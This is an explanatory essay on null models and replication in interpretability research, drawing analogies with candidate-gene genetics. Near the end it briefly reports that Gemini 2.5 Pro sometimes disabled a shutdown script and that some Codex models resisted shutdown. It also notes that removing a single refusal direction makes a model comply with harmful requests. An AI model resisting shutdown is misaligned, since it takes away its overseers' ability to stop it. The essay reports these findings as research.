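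The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers kept more of it, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the typical spread among the random versions. So the trained layers contribute to the model's map of the world, but a good part of the map is already in the embeddings.

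### Which null model?

Different null models help to answer different questions:

| Null model | What stays the same | What a researcher can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Whether the result depends on training at all |
| Reinitialised blocks (random weights in some layers) | The rest of the trained network, such as its embeddings | Whether those layers learned something that adds to the result |
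| Randomly rotated activations | The distances and angles between activations | Whether the result depends on particular neurons or directions |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Whether the method could fit meaningless labels equally well |

The wrong null model can make the test useless. Rotating the activations makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction. Every rotated version would match the real network, so the p-value would be 1 however much the network had learned. But rotation is a sensible null model for claims about single neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

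Comparing against shuffled labels has the opposite weakness, because a network that had learned nothing would probably pass the test. Favourable and hostile reviews use different words, so a probe on a BERT with random weights would probably beat probes trained on shuffled labels.

### Sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using the normal version of each model, several randomised versions, and a control. The control kept its trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each word every time the word appeared, so the features had no consistent words to respond to.

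To score a feature, the researchers showed another language model texts that activated the feature and asked for a description. The language model then had to use the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored worse than those from the trained ones. This fits an earlier study of one-layer models, in which such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones.

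The descriptions of features in random networks may have been accurate. If a feature is active only on the word "serendipitous", describing it that way is accurate and easy to confirm. A random network can have features like this because it gives each word its own pattern of activations. The score measures how well someone can describe a feature, so a feature can score well even if the network didn't have to learn it.

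Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the two kinds of network. It is the entropy of a feature's activity, which measures how widely the activity spreads over different words:

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word $w$. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, entropy was generally lower, and the features didn't become more complex in later layers.

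High entropy alone doesn't show that a network has learned something, because entropy was also high in the noise control, where features responded to all sorts of words for no reason. A feature that responds to many different words and is still easy to describe would be better evidence of learning than a high score on either measure alone.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on ordinary language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, but kept some parts of each SAE at or near random values. In their main comparison, SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting points scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there, the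 partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

But these SAEs had a lot of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with whatever it turned towards. That is about thirty times the typical similarity between two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, which is about 0.02.

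When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions completely fixed at random values, the SAEs did noticeably worse. One type accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%, and another scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts instead of 0.72 to 0.74. Learning the directions therefore does improve benchmark scores, though less than one would hope. On a test of whether a single feature could pick out a concept such as sentiment, some SAEs with fixed random directions did as well as normal ones. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often match the concept by chance.

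The team also tested for the opposite of false positives, real features that a method misses. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### When the map does the work

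Interventions can succeed on random networks too. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether the network responds to changes as the algorithm would. For IOI, the task with Mary and John, they might propose that the model works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses the order to choose a name. They copy the model's value for the order from one sentence, insert it while the model processes another, and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

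To do this they must know where the model stores the value. They train an alignment map, a function that converts the activations into a new set of variables, one of which should be the name order. Most researchers allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task, so a match would not show which algorithm the network uses. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input.

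In experiments with a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights matched the IOI algorithm 100% of the time, although they couldn't do the task. In a much smaller random network, the maps reached over 80% on a different task, judging whether two pairs of items both matched or both didn't. The map is itself a neural network that researchers train to produce the predicted answers, so it can perform the computation itself as long as the random network keeps different inputs distinguishable.

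Two tests did separate learned mechanisms from ones the map had supplied. With linear maps, the match for Pythia-410m improved during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, and came close to perfect only at the end. And when Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names that weren't in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they may also have supplied part of the answer.

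*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a reply from philosophers and computer scientists, accepts the proof. It argues that a network may implement all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, but that most of them explain very little, because a good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If the child is using a general idea of sameness, they should also be able to tell whether two arrows match. By this standard, the failure on new names counts heavily against the flexible maps.

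### Baselines that need no network

Sometimes the right comparison is a simple calculation that doesn't involve a network. Biologists train models such as scGPT and Geneformer on the gene activity of millions of individual cells, and some have claimed that the models' attention weights reveal which genes regulate which others. A 2026 stress test of the two models, with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests, gave this claim little support.

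Simple facts about each gene, such as how much its activity varies between cells, explained most of the apparent signal. Once the analysis included those facts, attention weights did not improve overall predictions of how cells respond when experimenters turn a gene up or down. Removing the attention heads that best matched known gene regulation also harmed the models' performance the least.

Some findings held up. In Geneformer, the signal for known regulatory links grew stronger with depth and peaked around the fifteenth of 18 layers. At that peak, 97% of the signal remained after controlling for genes that tend to be active together. Attention also reliably identified targets for 7 of the 18 regulatory genes that had enough data. A comparison with random weights might have missed the larger problem, because a trained model could beat a random one just by learning which genes vary a lot.

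### Why passing is a low bar

Passing the test shows only that a network scored better than the null model. Trained networks differ from random ones in many ways, so a significant difference doesn't favour one account of what the network learned over another. For example, statements about Mahale's circuits were more consistent than statements about random circuits of the same sizes, but analysts with different settings would still have described Mahale's circuits differently. Differences in ancestry caused a similar problem for candidate gene researchers.

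In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a false claim can pass in a trained network, even with a linear map. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, making it look as if gender determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

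As an invented example, suppose the idle neuron's value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". The value along the verb direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, so the two subjects sit at (−3, −1) and (3, −1). The map picks out the diagonal halfway between the neuron and the verb direction. Replacing the man's value along that diagonal with the woman's adds 3 to both numbers, which gives (0, 2). The value along the verb direction is now positive, so the model writes "are", although both subjects were singular.

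The team found features of this kind in trained models, on grammatical agreement and on adding two-digit numbers. Random weights would be a poor null model here, because a random network is unlikely to have a direction that controls the verb, so the trained network would easily outperform it. A stricter check is to keep the trained network and test a claim known to be false. If a method confirms that a subject's gender decides between "is" and "are", researchers have little reason to trust it when it confirms something more plausible.

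## What has happened when published interpretability findings were tested again?

Retests have often supported the broad outline of an interpretability finding but not its details. For example, researchers have found that several models solve the same task in similar ways, but the exact circuits proposed for the task usually fail strict tests.

### Strict tests of four circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) set out criteria for an ideal circuit and tested four published circuits against those criteria. Two were in GPT-2 small. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI, the task with Mary and John, and the other was for the greater-than task, which is to complete a date range with a later year. The remaining two were in toy models. One was an induction circuit, and the other predicted the next item in a docstring, the text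 that documents a function in Python code.

If a circuit is equivalent to the full model, each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The team accepted any share between 40% and 60%. They also tested independence. If the circuit alone performs the task, removing it should leave a model whose score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score. To test minimality, meaning that a circuit has no unnecessary edges, they added random paths to each circuit and checked whether removing an original edge had a larger effect than removing most of the added ones.

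| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits came from networks that researchers had compiled from known programs, so it is at least possible for a circuit to pass. But passing means only that the test didn't detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure the statistical power of their equivalence and independence tests.

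The circuits that failed were still far better than chance. Those for IOI and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will often lack an essential edge. If a task needs 20 particular edges, and each has a 90% chance of being included, the circuit will contain all 20 only about 12% of the time. But the result does show that the failed circuits included edges that matter.

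Shi's team could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness, so the published circuits had included many edges that mattered little. The failed independence tests suggest that relevant parts had also been left out, since the rest of the model still carried information relevant to the task.

### Prompts on which a circuit fails

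A circuit can match the model well on average and still fail on particular prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits did worst. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, which gave a million pairs. They measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical.

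For IOI, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. The worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't identify those parts. The dataset had only eight objects, so objects it didn't include may also lead to high divergence.

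The greater-than circuit did much better, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The corrupted prompt explains these cases. Its war always started in a year ending in 01, so nearly all the later years in that century were possible end years, whereas a war that starts in 1794 leaves only a few.

These tests were stricter than the original ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso varied the place and object in the corrupted prompts as well as the names. KL divergence also covers every word the model might have produced, not just the two names. The high divergence therefore doesn't contradict the circuit's good score on the original measure, but it shows how much that measure leaves out.

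Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that an explanation of a model should also account for its wrong answers. They tested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit and three found by automated methods, replacing all activations outside each circuit with averages. All four circuits matched GPT-2 small's answer on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. On the rest, the circuits gave the right name.

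GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so ordinary faithfulness scores barely reflect this problem. The circuits might do worse on the model's mistakes because models tend to make mistakes when the two names are nearly tied, where a small inaccuracy can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that were equally close to a tie. The gap narrowed on some other tasks but remained for all the IOI circuits.

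They then tried to repair Wang and colleagues' circuit. They chose 63 additions from 3,574 possibilities, each one head at one position in the sentence, and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 of these prompts wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of the mistakes and the extended one reproduced 169. Random additions of a similar kind did worse, so the chosen heads probably contribute to the mistakes.

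However, the extended circuit agreed with the model slightly less often on prompts the model got right. This drop of 0.41 percentage points amounts to about 106 prompts, while the extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes. The extension therefore explains the model's mistakes much better, but its overall agreement with the model is only slightly higher.

### The same algorithm in other models

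The general account of IOI has held up better than the exact circuit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights at many points during training. It found that all the models used the main steps Wang and colleagues had described.

To check that these steps mattered, the team measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. It stayed fairly stable through training even though the individual heads changed. In Pythia-160m, for example, one head started acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task.

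This fits Makou and colleagues' later finding that circuits with different edges can do the same job. It also suggests a list of heads is the wrong thing to replicate. A claim such as "head 6 in layer 4 moves names" could be true of one model at one point in training and false soon after, while the description of the algorithm stays true.

The models differed in some details. Pythia-160m didn't use the heads that detect duplicate names, though the larger models did. Heads that had made the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small helped in Pythia by suppressing the wrong name.

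Induction heads also held up well. Earlier research had found that they appear after 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of all sizes, and in most of the Pythia models they appeared soon after 2 billion. The induction circuit was the most successful of the four that Shi and colleagues tested, although it was in a toy model.

There are reasons to be cautious about both results. All the Pythia models have similar designs and learned from the same data, so they are less independent than models from different developers would be. The team used only 70 IOI prompts. They also identified heads by testing for roles that researchers already knew about, which makes a familiar algorithm easier to find than an unfamiliar one. Tigges and colleagues also point out that harder tasks may have more varied solutions.

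### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against a list of them. But if SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets by training some probes on SAE features and others on the raw activations. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page.

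The researchers expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as when there were few examples or many wrong labels, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data.

For a fair comparison, the team imagined an analyst who chooses the best of five standard methods on validation data before seeing the test results, then added SAE probes to the analyst's options. With plenty of good data, the analyst would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data would have been slightly worse than without the SAE option. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when data was scarce or unbalanced. Validation scores would have been misleading when labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, so in those cases the team compared SAE probes directly with ordinary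 ones and found that the SAE probes did no better.

Kantamneni and colleagues had published more encouraging results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the new results as "substantially more negative" and write that they had repeatedly seen promising gains from SAEs disappear when they found a strong, simpler method to compare them with.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety task. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on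 the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

The SAE did help the team find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. A probe could have learned these differences, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, instead of harmfulness. The team removed them before comparing the probes, so the ordinary probe may have benefited from the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect such problems.

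These results, along with negative results from other groups, led the DeepMind team to make SAE research a lower priority. The results count against the hope that SAEs would quickly become the best tool for such tasks, but they don't show that SAE features are false. As Smith and colleagues point out, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case an SAE couldn't find one.

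Later research has mostly added to the doubts. Korznikov and colleagues found that three types of SAE missed over 90% of the features in artificial data, which may help explain the poor results. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can behave alike without learning the same features. In one comparison, an SAE trained on a hundredth of the usual data scored 0.76 on a probing test, compared with 0.81 for the standard one. A good score is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would find the same features.

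A newer tool has done better on a practical test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. AI agents with this tool outperformed the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. SAEs lacked this kind of evidence. But the team that built the tool also ran the test, and the history of SAE probing is a good reason to wait for tests by others.

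### Trying famous results on other models

The best-known demonstrations often involve private models, so outsiders can only look for similar results in other models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a replication of the basic results of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The replication used 32 existing SAEs, one for each layer of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. It reproduced Anthropic's results qualitatively, but the paper also presents examples of failures to warn readers against generalising from the successes. These examples were also selected, so they show that failures exist but not how common they are.

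*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models to retest the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes before it starts a line of poetry. It reports reproducing the general shape of the original effect, but not the circuit. Changing activations at the right place changed the rhyme, but none of its probes found the planned words at the end of the previous line, where the original study had located them.

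The retest is only weak evidence against the original claim, because the open models it used had at most 2.6 billion weights and might not plan in the same way as Claude. It also revealed a problem with measuring success in steering experiments. If researchers push a model towards the word "rabbit" and it writes "rabbit", they may have forced the word into the output without affecting any plan.

Claims about introspection have been retested in a similar way. In 2025 Jack Lindsey began experiments in which he added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated similar experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Other explanations could account for much of what had looked like introspection. Shiller couldn't test the models most likely to introspect, because they are private,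 and argues that researchers with access to them should have to show that they differ from the models already tested.

### Were single neurons unreadable after all?

Negative findings can fail retests too. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because single neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the autumn of 2026, several of those researchers questioned that evidence.

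In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples, such as a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early network, were easy to interpret. With the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata blames most of the confusion on weak tools and flaws in the architecture, but calls this a working hypothesis.

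*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons in language models add to the output, not only at what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

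*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also reports that neurons are easier to describe and predict than most researchers had thought. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation. The older observations may still correctly describe what activates a neuron. If there was a mistake, it was concluding that a neuron with such varied inputs has no coherent function.

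### Two explanations of one small network

Lan and colleagues' call for better auditing opens with contradictory papers about how small networks learn group operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of actions that can be done one after another, such as the ways of shuffling five cards. Doing one shuffle and then another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, which the network must identify.

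Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks use cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all the shuffles that put the same card on top. A network could find the answer by narrowing down which cosets contain it.

Wu and colleagues (2025) then combined the two accounts, each partly right, into a single framework. A replication that tested only whether the first paper was true or false would not have shown this.

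The case is also worrying because the problem is so small. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, and therefore 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles, so researchers can test a network on every input it could receive. Two careful teams still reached different conclusions. A better theory settled the matter, which a larger sample of inputs couldn't have done.

### Who checks findings now

Most retests so far have come from researchers who wanted to improve a method or write a critical paper. Second Look Research is an exception because its main purpose is replication. In the summer of 2026 it ran a fellowship for replicating AI safety experiments, and it planned to have a part-time undergraduate rerun some of them on new models for up to about $5,000 per paper. Many of its examples concern models' behaviour, such as whether their written reasoning reliably indicates what they will do, so only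 part of this work is relevant to interpretability.

Better software should make findings easier to check. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open framework for running interpretability studies and uses it to reproduce two established ones.

AI agents can also do some of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that reads a study's report, runs its code and tries to apply its findings to new data or models. On 30 pieces of interpretability research, the agent found 67 of the 87 problems human experts had found, plus 51 they had missed. Its judgments matched the experts' more than 80% of the time, but this fell to about 45% when it couldn't run the code.

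More than 90% of the 30 pieces had at least one reproducibility failure. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, so this is not the failure rate for published interpretability research. The evaluating agent also checked each piece three times and recorded a failure if any check failed. Many failures were practical problems, such as missing software packages, that don't make a conclusion false.

Some discrepancies were more serious. One report gave a circuit a score of 0.66, but the evaluating agent got 0.72. The AI agent behind the original study had used only some of the examples. The new score was better, but the discrepancy casts doubt on how the study measured its result.

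Rerunning the same code has limited value even if it reproduces the result exactly, because it repeats any bugs and uses the same favourable examples. Rewriting the experiment from scratch takes longer but is more likely to expose a mistake. Testing the claim on new prompts or another model checks whether it is too broad, which it could be even if the original code has no bugs.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, had their AI research system reproduce experiments from 16 existing papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 scored how reliably it carried out the experiments, and the system outperformed Claude Code and another AI research system. A failed reproduction would have counted against the system rather than the paper, so the scores don't measure how many of the papers' findings were right.

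Lan and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement, which they call continuous reviewing. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a shared platform, and anyone could add to them at any time. Such results are now often buried in forum threads, chat servers and private messages. The platform would also track which claims depend on which others, so a failed experiment could cast doubt on later work that relied on the claim it tested.

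They propose turning practices that prove useful on the platform into guidelines for auditors, but warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The proposal depends on researchers volunteering their time, often for results too small to publish as papers.

### Why there is no replication rate

No study has measured what share of interpretability findings replicate. Geneticists could estimate this share for their own findings, as Duncan and Keller did for gene-by-environment interactions, because they had many attempts to replicate similar findings. Interpretability researchers have retested few findings, and they chose most of those for specific reasons rather than at random.

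Suppose that a share $s$ of all findings is sound, that researchers retest sound findings with probability $r_s$ and unsound ones with probability $r_u$, and that every retest gives the right verdict. The share of retested findings that hold up is then

$$\frac{s\,r_s}{s\,r_s + (1-s)\,r_u}$$

If half of 1,000 findings are sound, the share that holds up on retesting can still be far from 50%, depending on which findings are retested. Critics who look for suspicious claims might retest 50 unsound findings and only 10 sound ones, so 17% would hold up. Researchers who mostly retest results they trust and want to build on might retest 50 sound findings and 10 unsound ones, so 83% would hold up.

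Both kinds of selection probably happen in interpretability, so it is hard to tell whether the published record is too negative or too positive. Researchers may also be less likely to write up a retest if it confirms a famous result, or if it fails and they suspect they made a mistake.

Retests also cluster on a few convenient cases. At least eight studies between 2024 and 2026 re-examined IOI, most of them in GPT-2 small. One of the newest, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), reused IOI, greater-than and docstring, along with an acronym task. Researchers have learned a lot from these studies about how to test a circuit, but little about the thousands of findings that nobody has retested.

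## Where does the comparison with genetics break down?

The biggest difference is that interpretability researchers can experiment on the network they want to explain. Candidate gene researchers compared people who already had different alleles, and who might also differ in ancestry, diet or income. Someone who patches an attention head compares two runs of the same network on the same prompt, so any change in the output must come from the patch.

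Experimenting on a network rules out hidden differences, like ancestry in genetic studies, but it doesn't guarantee the right explanation. Geneticists' experiments on the serotonin transporter gene in mice only made a false claim about people more believable. Likewise, an experiment on a network shows how the altered network behaves, which may differ from how the network normally works.

### When other parts compensate

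Removing a component can make it look unimportant because other parts take over, as the backup heads did in the IOI circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same compensation between whole attention layers, where one makes up for the loss of another. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this self-repair for single heads on ordinary text.

They began with a head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the correct next word without going through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the correct word's score:

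$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and the replacement removes all of it, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the change in the score alone would understate the head's direct effect by more than half.

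Self-repair does not always require another component to change its behaviour. A language model rescales its final activations to a standard size before it produces an answer. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. As an invented example, suppose the correct word's score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the rescaling increases the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the new score is 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for about 30% of self-repair.

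Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied so much from word to word that they can't correct for it with a fixed percentage. Removing a helpful attention head occasionally improved the prediction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair among the reasons that a complete account of a network still seems far out of reach.

Self-repair mostly leads researchers to miss components that matter, whereas candidate gene researchers mostly reported genes that didn't matter. But experiments on networks can also lead researchers to report components that don't matter.

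### When a patch opens a new pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can make an uninvolved part of a network look important. The problem arises when researchers patch one direction in the activations instead of a whole component. If $h$ is the network's activations on one input, $h'$ its activations on another, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

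$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Only the value along $v$ changes. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units and outputs its input. The researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in the value along a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, taken from a run on the input 5.

| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Weight in the output | Input 1 after the patch |
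|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | | 5 |

Normally, only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 follows the input but has no connection to the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Changing the activations along the mixed direction turns the difference between the inputs in unit 1 into a nonzero value in unit 2. The output becomes 5, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores its input, although unit 3 still holds a 1.

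Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry information about which name comes first in an IOI sentence, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed little. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, even with new names and sentence templates. After the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly increased it. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

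A direction elsewhere in the model, in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), passed these checks. Removing its disconnected part made little difference.

Within two months, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which objects to calling these results illusions. They point out that unit 3, the obviously correct answer in the tiny network, fails one of the tests. Some mixtures of units 2 and 3 cancel out in the output, so most of unit 3's direction counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the unit's effect. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything.

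The objection to that test is convincing, but the comparison with the whole layer doesn't depend on the test. If transferring a layer's entire contents has no such effect, it is hard to see how the layer could normally provide the information.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made this comparison at 18,221 places in six small models. A trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them (about 90%). In one example, a model had to judge a film from the sentence "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." At the word "cherished", partway through the model, copying the whole state had 9% of the effect of swapping in an entire negative or positive review, while the trained direction had 86%.

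Changing part of the state can affect the answer more than changing all of it, because the rest of the state would have counteracted the effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to matching the whole state's effect, most of the extra effect disappeared. So the large effects came mainly from training directions to have large effects.

After the patch in the tiny network, unit 2 has a value that no input would give it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common types of intervention push activations outside their natural range. They consider this harmless if it doesn't affect the computation in question and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. However, they demonstrated the pernicious kind only in artificial examples.

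*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for several results together: patching a component restores a behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Self-repair can make a genuine component fail the removal test, and the effect of Makelov's misleading direction did carry over to new examples. Still, researchers can expose many misleading interventions by running others, such as a whole-state patch, which takes only a few runs of the model. Candidate gene researchers had no way to check a result with so little effort.

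### Cheap reruns and cheap searches

Anyone with a copy of a network can repeat an experiment on exactly the same object, so mistakes should be found quickly. The dispute over Makelov's paper began after two months, whereas a large analysis challenged the 2003 claim about 5-HTTLPR only after six years.

Mistakes can still go unnoticed for years if nobody checks for them. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the public code of CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models. The code swapped two sets of word positions, which affected 19 of the benchmark's 29 tasks. After they corrected it, several simpler methods scored much higher on those tasks, though the benchmark's top method still ranked first.

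Quick, inexpensive experiments also make it easier to search for a pleasing result. A geneticist who tried 180 analyses was limited to data that had taken years to collect. An interpretability researcher can also try new prompts, layers and models, and readers may see only the combination that worked. Some methods also search automatically. The training procedure that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied repeatedly adjusts a direction to make its effect larger, so running it even once tests many directions.

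Outsiders often can't rerun experiments on the strongest models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the model, because it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Another group, Palisade, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, but the Google team couldn't properly investigate those models because they were closed.

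### Large effects or thousands of small ones?

Candidate gene studies of depression failed largely because no common variant has a large effect on it. Some parts of neural networks do have large effects on a model's behavior. For example, Google DeepMind reports that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, so removing it makes the model comply.

Large effects are easy to detect, which makes positive results more trustworthy. In the earlier example, where 1 in 20 hypotheses is true, raising the studies' power from 9% to 100% would raise the share of positive results that are true from 9% to 51%. Nearly half would still be false, so researchers would still need stricter tests or hypotheses that are more likely to be true.

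However, the size of an effect in an interpretability experiment depends partly on how strongly researchers intervene, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whereas geneticists can't give a person ten times the normal dose of an allele.

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak, interacting connections. They think that explaining a model through its neurons and circuits is misguided, like forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule. They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph, because if a short explanation were enough, developers could have built a much smaller model.

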